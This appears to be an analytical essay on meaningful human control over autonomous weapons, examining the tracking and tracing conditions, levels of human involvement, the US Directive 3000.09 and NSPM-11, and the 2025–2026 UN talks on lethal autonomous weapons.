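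The commander chooses the trees. Another commander could have chosen open ground without making a mistake, because there is no agreed way to weigh a soldier's minutes against danger to the others. If the machine had chosen, the reasons would have narrowed its options but not explained its final choice. The vehicle left the decision to the commander, and it makes sense to leave such choices to a person who can adopt one option and answer for it.

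### Tracing: one person who understands and answers

Tracing connects what the system does to a person. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash but is still responsible, because they chose to drink and then drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines that many people design, inspect and operate. A pilot may have no time to overrule a collision-avoidance system in an emergency, but has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what is right. If the pilot could not have discovered a fault, responsibility may lie with the people who designed or inspected the aircraft.

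The condition requires at least one person in the design or use of the system who meets two tests. This person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. If *U*(*x*) means that person *x* passes the test of understanding, and *R*(*x*) that *x* passes the test of responsibility, the condition is

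∃*x* (*U*(*x*) ∧ *R*(*x*))

or "there is a person who passes both". It is easy to mistake this for

∃*x* *U*(*x*) ∧ ∃*y* *R*(*y*)

which allows one person to understand the system while a different person accepts responsibility for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know that it confuses tractors with tanks, but assume that commanders will take care of this. The commanders know they will answer for its attacks, but training has left them with too high an opinion of it. The second formula is true and the first is false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, and it can arise even if everybody acts in good faith.

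Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of such a gap. They argue that a series of human decisions leads to every deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. The tractor case has one too, which includes the programmers and the commanders. But nobody in it was in a position to see the danger and also felt obliged to act on it.

The legal scholar Roorda has argued that existing procedures are enough, because commanders who follow NATO's targeting rules will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and commanders who break the rules are to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require somebody at the scene, a view close to Wood's argument for control through limits set in advance. But a duty to understand a weapon does not make anyone able to understand it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general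 would have to judge before a launch, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to hacking, and whether the staff could switch it off immediately.

### How much control each weapon needs

Tracking and tracing apply to any machine, from a car to a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini focus on weapons and give people three jobs: catching errors that the machine's safeguards miss, being answerable in court, and deciding whether someone lives or dies. How much human involvement these jobs require depends on the weapon and its use. Like Wood, Amoroso and Tamburrini object that requiring approval for every shot would rule out widely accepted missile defences. But they also oppose ending all human control at the planning stage, because nobody could then react when civilians appear.

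They distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | The person's part | The program's part | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Does not choose | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among suggested targets | Suggests targets | By default |
| 3 | Approves or refuses a target | Selects the target | If states agree, for targets planned in advance or for places without civilians, such as the high seas |
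| 4 | Watches and can abort | Selects and attacks | If states agree, for defence against objects such as missiles |
| 5 | Sets the mission's goals beforehand | Selects and attacks | Almost never |

An exception to the default would be an "if-then" rule based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. If a weapon only defends against objects, and its surroundings are orderly enough, then a person may supervise it with a veto. If it learns, loiters or operates in a swarm, its behaviour is harder to predict, which counts in favour of levels 1 and 2.

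The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode, an operator marks out a "kill box" and the missile finds a target inside it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not list this among the exceptions, because the missile, not the operator, chooses what to hit. An early version that could work only in this way was incompatible with the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force urgently had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser. But Amoroso and Tamburrini regard the choice of targets as human if an operator fires several missiles at one particular line of tanks, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

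They would keep people involved even if machines became better than soldiers on average, because the two make different mistakes. In tests designed to fool them, vision programs have taken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily notice. Suppose that a machine wrongly identifies 2 percent of civilian vehicles as targets, and a person 5 percent. If their mistakes are independent and the weapon fires only when both agree, the share of civilian vehicles it attacks is

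0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 percent

The person is worse at the task than the machine, but adding the person cuts wrongful attacks to a twentieth. The drawback is that the weapon will also miss more genuine targets. The benefit depends on the person really looking. If automation bias leads the operator to approve half of the machine's selections without checking them, the figure becomes

0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 1 percent

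which is about half of what the machine would do alone.

It is harder to use numbers to make somebody legally responsible. A war crime normally requires intent or knowledge. If a learned component makes a bizarre error, the commander can say that the error was unforeseeable, and the programmers can say that the battlefield conditions were. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the idea that the state could pay compensation instead. Compensation repairs some of the harm, but nobody is declared guilty of a crime.

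### Calvert's operating principles

Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, has tried to turn the theory into practical guidance for any autonomous machine. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) draws nine principles from writing on weapons, driving and health care.

Several of them concern who influences the machine. Designers should separate people close to its operation, such as a drone's operator, from distant ones, such as its manufacturer, the regulator and society. They should examine the whole system, including its surroundings, and involve a broad range of affected people. They should make clear which tasks belong to the operator and which to the machine.

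Other principles concern what happens over time. Designers should apply the requirements of human control when they build a machine and again when they evaluate it in service. They should also plan for improvement both during use and through redesign. For example, an operator who sees a drone mistake a tractor for a tank at dusk may learn to distrust it in that light, and the manufacturer may change the software. Calvert also counts a machine's own learning as improvement during use, but in a weapon such learning could make earlier tests out of date. Calvert adds redundancy to the earlier theory, such as a remote supervisor who can take over.

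The remaining two principles are tracking and tracing, so the list partly restates the ideas it was supposed to make practical. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because somebody has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each machine. The framework is more useful for mapping influence, though it doesn't show how much influence is enough. For a drone, such a map might reveal that operators have no way to report a recurring error to the people who write the software.

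The advice to involve affected people also suits cars better than weapons. Pedestrians can vote for the government that regulates cars, but the civilians whom a weapon endangers often live in another country, and the army using the weapon is unlikely to consult them about its design.

### What engineering can supply

Each part of meaningful human control has a counterpart in autonomics, but the match is much closer for some parts than for others.

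| What control requires | What engineers can supply | What they cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon responds to the facts | Varied test scenes, records of what it perceived, measured error rates | A decision on how many errors are acceptable |
| It responds to the relevant reasons | Explicit rules, priorities and enforced limits | The choice of whose reasons count, and judgement when they conflict |
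| Somebody understands it | Readable explanations, realistic simulators | Time and willingness to learn |
| That person is responsible for it | Records of who authorised what, locks that require authorisation | A person with real authority, and institutions that hold that person to account |

Autonomics adds most to the requirement that a weapon respond to facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system's responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable, but they offer no method for showing this. The scenario generators that Sifakis and Harel propose could supply part of one. Engineers could simulate the same street with and without children, in snow and in sunshine, to test directly how the software responds when the facts change. Equipment that records what the software perceives, which Verma also wants, would reveal when it mistook a husky for a wolf. But the tests can vary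 only features that somebody thought of or that a generator can produce.

Engineers can implement a judgement about moral reasons, but somebody else has to make it. Sifakis's explicit knowledge base would provide valuable evidence about tracking, because engineers could inspect a machine's rules. However, an accurately recorded rule can still be wrong, and a weapon that follows it will make the same wrong decision every time. Engineers can likewise enforce a commander's legal judgement that an attack would be proportionate, but that judgement can go out of date, as it did when the families drove into the valley.

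More capable software might apply a commander's reasons in circumstances the commander did not foresee. Kozlovski therefore describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to recognise, weigh and act on the right reasons. Solving it would greatly reduce how often a weapon acts against its commander's intentions, but it would not make anyone accountable for the result.

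*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* reports that, for meaningful human control, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers has recommended audit trails, systems that can explain their decisions to operators, and responsible human operators. Engineers can build the first two, but an armed force has to provide the operators.

What an audit trail proves depends on the kind of responsibility in question. Kozlovski distinguishes between being a fair target for blame, being able to explain a decision, and having made a decision that reflects one's own values. In one example, a manager called Herbert rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited program that is biased against Black women. A record would prove that Herbert made the final decision. It would not enable him to explain the rejection if nobody can tell how the program reached its recommendation,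 and it would show little about whether he is prejudiced. An officer who approves a target recommended by an opaque program is in much the same position.

### Two weapons that fail differently

Suppose a navy has an armed patrol boat that passes every engineering test. It stays in its zone, identifies objects correctly, and records everything. Software at headquarters sends it out whenever radar detects an intruder. The officer who approved the rules has retired. The duty officer and headquarters each believe that the other decides on attacks. One night the boat sinks a fishing vessel that meets every condition in the rules, and four people die.

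Nothing malfunctioned. The records show which sensor detected the vessel and which rule permitted the attack, but no person decided on it. Engineers could add a lock that keeps the boat in harbour until an officer signs for the mission, which would give investigators a name. But if the officer signs without knowing how the boat treats a vessel that strays into the zone, the tracing condition is still not met. The navy would also have to train the officer, allow the officer to refuse, and make clear who would answer for a mistake.

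Suppose an army has a drone with the opposite fault. Its commander is well trained, watches the video closely, approves every strike and expects to answer for each one. At dusk the software labels a tractor as a tank, and the video is too poor to show the difference. The drone fails to track the facts, since it would show the same label whether the vehicle was a tank or a tractor. If the commander does not know how often this happens, tracing also fails, because it requires the commander to understand the weapon. A commander who does know satisfies the tracing condition and can hold fire, but the drone still fails the tracking condition.

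Engineers can solve this problem by measuring the error rate at dusk, fitting a better sensor or preventing the drone from suggesting targets in poor light. Paying more attention would not help, because it does not make the picture clearer.

Neither weapon is under meaningful human control, which requires both tracking and tracing. But one may be more dangerous than the other. If the boat attacks wrongly once in 1,000 attacks and the drone 50 times in 1,000, people who live nearby have good reason to prefer the boat. Meaningful human control does not measure how many people a weapon will kill by mistake, and a government that cared only about having someone to hold responsible could choose the drone.

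### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They take the term from Devitt, who tied it to advance control directives, but base their version on mission command. In mission command, which goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army, commanders state a mission's purpose and limits and leave the method to their subordinates.

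The argument starts by defining control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Such oversight needs a communication link, which an enemy can attack, and it slows a fast machine to human speed. Armies buy autonomous machines for situations where links fail and time is short, so requiring this kind of control takes away much of the benefit. Armies also have long experience of giving authority to subordinates whom nobody can watch. On this argument, armies should therefore certify machines for particular missions, give them the commander's intent and let them act within it.

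This is a strong argument against any rule that a person must watch every attack. It is much weaker against tracking and tracing, because neither requires a permanent link. The evacuation vehicle follows the commander's priorities, and the commander understands what it can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could therefore well accept that it is under meaningful human control, which would make the dispute largely one of terminology.

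The evidence that machines are ready for mission command is thin. A 2020 assessment found that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in part. Hepworth and colleagues raise the last four to a "yes", with qualifications. They base this on a fictional story they wrote, in which the vehicle interprets its orders well. Because they chose that outcome, the story is not evidence that a real vehicle would do the same.

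A more basic objection is that a machine, unlike a human subordinate, cannot take on any responsibility. Officers can give a lieutenant freedom partly because the lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for obeying one. With a machine, more of the responsibility stays with the commander, who may have less idea of what it will do. Hepworth and colleagues insist that people remain accountable, but they place accountability at the level of the military unit as a whole, whereas tracing requires at least one accountable person.

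They also suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank to show what each one is fit to do. They do not mean to humanise the machines, but they know how easily soldiers do so, and a rank would probably not discourage it. For example, they write that if a quirk in its programming made a supply vehicle follow the platoon sergeant everywhere, the soldiers might conclude that it had bonded with the sergeant and treat it like a military dog.

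### Whether the word "meaningful" is the obstacle

Another complaint is that the phrase has delayed the regulation it was supposed to bring about. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the failure of more than a dozen years of talks. Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think it covers an engineer who wrote part of the targeting software years earlier. Holland Michel argues that states cannot agree on a rule whose central word allows both readings.

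The article's second criticism is that the word "meaningful" is too passive. An army can install a stop button, appoint a responsible officer and satisfy a checklist without requiring anyone to think. Holland Michel proposes "mindful" human control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when tiredness or prejudice may be affecting a decision. Weapons could encourage this, for example by requiring the user to check with another source that no civilians are nearby before approving an attack. Investigators could later ask whether the user had been attentive and had questioned the machine.

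The charge of passivity is convincing. The Patriot crews, for example, had a stop button but little chance of using it well. The charge of obstruction is weaker. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the same vagueness helped bring opposing governments into one discussion. The United Nations group had already moved to other wording by 2025, so the word can hardly be the main obstacle now. Governments that do not want a binding rule can dispute any term, and Holland Michel accepts that international dysfunction is part of the cause.

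"Mindful" also has problems. Hawley's work on Patriot suggests that hardly anyone can stay undistracted through hours when nothing happens. Holland Michel writes that a mindful act cannot be rushed, which would seem to exclude an operator with 14 seconds to identify a missile. And the commander whose drone had poor vision was fully mindful, which suggests that mindfulness alone is not enough. The proposal is better as a standard for the person than as a replacement for the whole requirement, and the article allows for that use.

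### Objections that better engineering cannot meet

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. He argued that they could be more precise than soldiers, would not tire, and would not commit crimes out of fear or anger. He did not assume that engineers would succeed in building such weapons, but he thought that if they did, refusing to use them would mean accepting preventable civilian deaths.

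Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, replies that even better performance would not justify giving machines authority over life and death, because people who do something serious to others owe them reasons. Giving reasons in this sense requires recognising others as entitled to demand them, accepting blame if the reasons are bad, and standing by a commitment. Machines do none of this, however advanced they are. A language model that writes a fluent justification for an attack would not change the argument, because it would not be accepting any responsibility.

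Battaglia's objection that autonomous weapons cannot give reasons is strong against some of these weapons and weak against others. A rifle cannot give reasons either, but the soldier who fires it can. A commander who decided to destroy the tanks in an empty valley can likewise explain why an autonomous weapon destroyed them. If a learned component instead selected one person among many for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, the commander can explain the launch but not why this person died. This difference fits Amoroso and Tamburrini's view that the necessary control varies with the weapon and its use.

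Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, make an objection that would remain even if the commander could explain every death. The two law professors assume that machines will follow the law of war as well as people do, or better. They then argue as follows:

1. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to.
2. Soldiers can therefore spare an enemy whom they could lawfully kill, for any reason or none.
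3. This freedom is part of human dignity and helps to keep war humane.
4. A weapon that attacks without human involvement removes the freedom, because it uses force to the full extent that the law allows.

They conclude that a person should be able to intervene during the attack itself. Their main illustration comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature instead of a fascist.

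Engineers could try to program such restraint. A commander might forbid attacks on anyone who is half-dressed, and that rule would have saved this man. But Shany and Shereshevsky value the possibility that someone will refuse at the last moment for a reason nobody expected, which a rule cannot capture. If soldiers spare 20 of every 1,000 lawful targets, engineers could also program a weapon to spare the same proportion at random. As many people would survive, but nobody would have shown them mercy.

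The most serious reply is that a soldier who is free to spare an enemy out of pity is also free to kill a civilian out of rage. Suppose that soldiers spare those 20 enemies but unlawfully kill 30 civilians, while machines spare nobody and kill 5 civilians. Replacing the soldiers with machines would then kill 20 more combatants but save 25 civilians, who had a stronger claim to protection. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge this problem for arguments based on compassion. They try to avoid it by basing their own case on the value of choice rather than on the number of lives it saves. Readers who think that the law of war exists to reduce suffering will find that hard to accept, and no test result could settle the disagreement.

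The argument also applies beyond autonomous weapons. An artillery crew firing at coordinates 20 kilometres away can refuse the order, but it cannot see the people it is firing at. Shany and Shereshevsky mention soldiers who depend on coordinates from a distant command centre, but they still see an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and advisory software, because a person can reject the software's advice. That difference is real if the person sees the target and has time to think. An officer who receives a ranked list of coordinates has the same legal freedom to hold fire as Orwell had, but would not learn that the man was half-dressed.

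## What governments require

Governments have written rules for autonomous weapons but have not agreed on how much human control is enough. The rules require up to three things: that people be able to intervene while the weapon acts, that people set limits in advance, and that the weapon be proven reliable. For the drone that hunts tanks in a valley, these would mean a link that can carry a recall order, a fixed area and flight time, and test results showing how often it mistakes tractors for tanks. A drone could meet the second and third requirements even if nobody could recall it.

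### The American directive

The best-known national rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public version dates from 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...".

Much of the directive's detail concerns proof of reliability. Engineers have to verify the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The results must give officials sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected. The directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of tests, so officials decide how much confidence is sufficient.

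The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within limits of time and area, set in advance to match its commander's intent. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. The weapon itself must do this when it reaches a limit. If the drone has an hour to search the valley, it must stop when the hour is up, but it doesn't have to stop if families arrive after 20 minutes, unless its commander made such arrivals a reason to abort.

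The ability to intervene is the least general of the three requirements. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but only operator-supervised weapons, with a person on the loop, must by definition let their operators halt an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The directive does not ban weapons that nobody can communicate with after launch.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive this procedure, but not the legal review.

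Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised ones that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. A new weapon like Patriot would probably qualify, though it would still have to pass the tests. The exemption makes sense if officials trust supervision, but supervision failed in the Patriot shootings of 2003.

According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

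### Human judgment and human control

The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment over the use of force" means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can therefore meet the requirement entirely before launch, by studying the target area and choosing when to attack. This is close to Wood's view that people need to be in the loop only when they set the rules.

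A requirement of human control over each attack would be stricter about timing than the American wording, because somebody would have to be able to affect the attack itself. But it could demand less judgment. The lieutenant whose Patriot battery shot down the Tornado could have held fire, and so had control in this sense, but was in a poor position to judge what the aircraft was. The American wording at least makes judgment the aim. Its main weakness is that the department wanting the weapon also decides how much judgment is "appropriate".

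### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11). DefenseScoop (2026) reports that it orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that.

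The government had published no new version by late September, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays a Washington Post investigation. None appears to have come out by early December either. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the revision without publishing it. Either way, the public cannot tell what has changed.

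Under the memorandum, as summarized by Small Wars Journal (2026), the updated directive should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. This requirement concerns who may give a weapon orders, and a drone that obeys the right officer can still attack the wrong vehicle.

The summary also lists a demand that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and a rule that contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. "Controllable" therefore partly means that the government, not the company that made the software, decides whether it runs. An army can reasonably want this, since a supplier that could switch off a missile defence would endanger the people behind it. But the rule doesn't give more time to an operator who has 14 seconds to identify a missile.

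The memorandum also makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but the obligations in that passage concern the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. The passage does not address who is responsible for a wrongful attack abroad.

### The United Nations draft on human control

The United Nations expert group's draft of December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining two terms that the American policy keeps separate. It also lists measures states should use to ensure such judgement and control.

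The most developed government requirements are limits set in advance. The GGE on LAWS lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A careful commander would set almost the same limits for a drone. States should also keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter, use it only against military objects, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human involvement, including by learning as it operates.

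The provision on intervention is much weaker. States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a drone that nobody can contact would comply if it destroyed itself after an hour.

The draft calls for tests and realistic simulations as proof of reliability, so that commanders and operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do, but it sets no maximum error rate. An army that found its drone mistook 20 percent of tractors for tanks could satisfy this provision by warning its commanders. A separate provision would still prohibit the commanders from using a weapon if they could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. In August 2026, the ICRC singled out that prohibition as one that states should keep.

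Under other provisions, states should train the people who use the weapon, give them controls they can understand, and reduce automation bias as much as possible. These are sensible responses to what went wrong with Patriot, but most are only recommendations. The firm prohibitions largely restate existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians.

China's 2022 working paper for the same talks puts more weight on human intervention. China would accept highly autonomous weapons if people could suspend them at any time. It proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, which it described by five features, including that nobody can terminate them once they start and that they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a working off switch would exempt it, and few armies would want a weapon without one.

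### What states removed in September 2026

By September 2026, more than 70 states accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group then adopted a weaker version.

Tan reports that on the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive deletions in a closed session without cameras or campaigners. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The deleted text included requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Tan's account relies on three unnamed people and on documents that the Washington Post saw.

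The reported deletions weaken the requirements for testing and human intervention, because tests are supposed to prove predictability and reliability, and reviewing a target gives a person the chance to intervene. The third kind of requirement, limits on time, area and targets, is not among the reported deletions, so the adopted text probably relies on those limits more than the draft did.

According to the same account, several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive resemble what the Americans helped to delete. This is less contradictory than it looks, because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, and was then under orders to rewrite it, while other governments could hold the United States to an international text, at least politically.

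It is unclear how much of the language on human control survived. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reports that phrases about human control and protection disappeared. But a few hours before the group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate still spoke of references to control and human judgment "throughout the text". According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate added that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

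Campaigners had to adjust their demands. During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, arguing that anything less would undo 12 years of progress. Three days after the session ended, the organisation regretted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect that progress, but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

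A change in wording may have widened the rules. Earlier drafts covered only technology "functionally integrated" with a weapon, whereas the adopted text covers components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this looser phrase could include a sensor or an analysis program simply because it can contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

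### The November review conference

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the main positions:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.
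- The United States preferred voluntary norms.
- Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and raised objections to the procedure.

Turkey had taken a position between these in September. It joined the consensus on the expert group's report but insisted that the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

If all 98 states belong to the convention, they make up about 77 percent of its 128 members. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

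Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last two days of talks. A clear majority had at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the key words were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

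The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. States will decide only at the end of that period whether it will be binding.

Løvold, who supports a treaty, regards this as a defeat, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". Both views have some basis. The previous mandate, quoted in a UN (2025) document, was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, so the group has moved from formulating elements to writing the whole instrument. The new mandate's verb, "elaborate", does not rule out a treaty. The United Nations committee that produced the 2024 convention against cybercrime also had a mandate to "elaborate" it. But unlike the new mandate, that one specified that the result would be a convention. Any state that dislikes the finished text can still refuse to make it binding.

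Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They would no longer need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country.

Voluntary declarations avoid the veto too, but they have been losing support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a blueprint for responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. China had endorsed the first summit's declaration but did not endorse the blueprint. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its agreement.

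### India's position and its hopes for standards

India has resisted moves towards binding rules. In December 2023 it was one of four states that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 states supported. The resolution's main practical step was to have the Secretary-General collect governments' views in a report. India argued that the subject belonged in the convention's expert group, where it has a veto that it lacks in the General Assembly. It also wanted the group to keep the word "lethal".

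This record makes it harder, though not impossible, for India to write the world's standards for autonomics, as Verma wants. Engineers can agree on how to record what a machine perceived without agreeing on whether a treaty should ban the machine. Governments that oppose a treaty might even accept technical standards more readily from India than from Austria or Mexico, because they would not suspect India of preparing a ban.

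Most governments that have taken a side want binding rules, and they would probably want a standard that helps show whether a weapon complies with them. India would have difficulty persuading these governments that its standards were more than a substitute for law, after opposing a resolution that mainly asked for a report.

The December draft asks states to test weapons and simulate their use but offers no method for either. The new mandate gives India an opportunity to propose one over the next two years, such as a shared way to measure how much worse recognition software performs in monsoon rain or dust. Such a proposal would be useful whether or not the final instrument is binding. It would be more convincing if India first used the method on its own weapons, but India still lacks certified laboratories for testing military drones.

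### Whether outsiders can check compliance

| Rule | Capacity to intervene | Advance limits | Proof of reliability | Check by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Off switch for operators; power to halt attacks only in supervised weapons | Time and area | Realistic tests, with no set error rate | None required |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | "Steerable" and "controllable", mainly a general aim | Left to the revised directive | "Reliable" and "robust", also general aims | None required |
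| United Nations draft, December 2025 | Timely deactivation, or self-destruction instead | Targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Tests and simulations, with no set error rate | Voluntary exchange of practices |
| United Nations report, September 2026 | Human review of targets reportedly removed | No reported removal | "Predictable" and "reliable" reportedly removed | No duty to share code or data, on Turkey's reading |

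None of these rules lets a foreign government or an international body inspect a weapon. The December draft encourages states to share how they conduct legal reviews, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. If a state's use of a weapon may have broken the law, that state investigates itself.

Americans have limited checks on their own government. DefenseScoop writes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. Congress's auditors can examine the department, and they found that the office overseeing responsible military AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Congress can also put requirements into law, which the Pentagon could not change by itself. A Senate panel approved rules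 on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Foreign inspectors would find some requirements much easier to check than others. They could confirm that a drone carries two missiles or has fuel for an hour, because changing either takes physical work. But an army could remove a boundary set in software the day after the inspectors left. A person's power to intervene would be similarly hard to verify, because an army could demonstrate a recall order on a test range and then send the drone to war in a mode that ignores it.

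Proof of reliability would demand the most access. To show with 95 percent confidence that a drone misidentifies fewer than 1 percent of tractors, inspectors would need to see about 300 representative trials without a mistake, since

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5 percent

Any update that changed how the drone recognises vehicles would mean starting the 300 trials again, and some armies want to retrain such software within three days. Few governments would let a rival watch the trials, because the rival would learn what confuses the drone.

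Inspectors could learn more after an attack if the weapon kept a record of what it detected and who authorised its use. An army could make later tampering detectable without publishing the record by giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone altered the file, the code would no longer match. The code would reveal nothing about the weapon, but it would prove only that the file had not changed since the army submitted the code, and investigators would still need the army to hand over the file.
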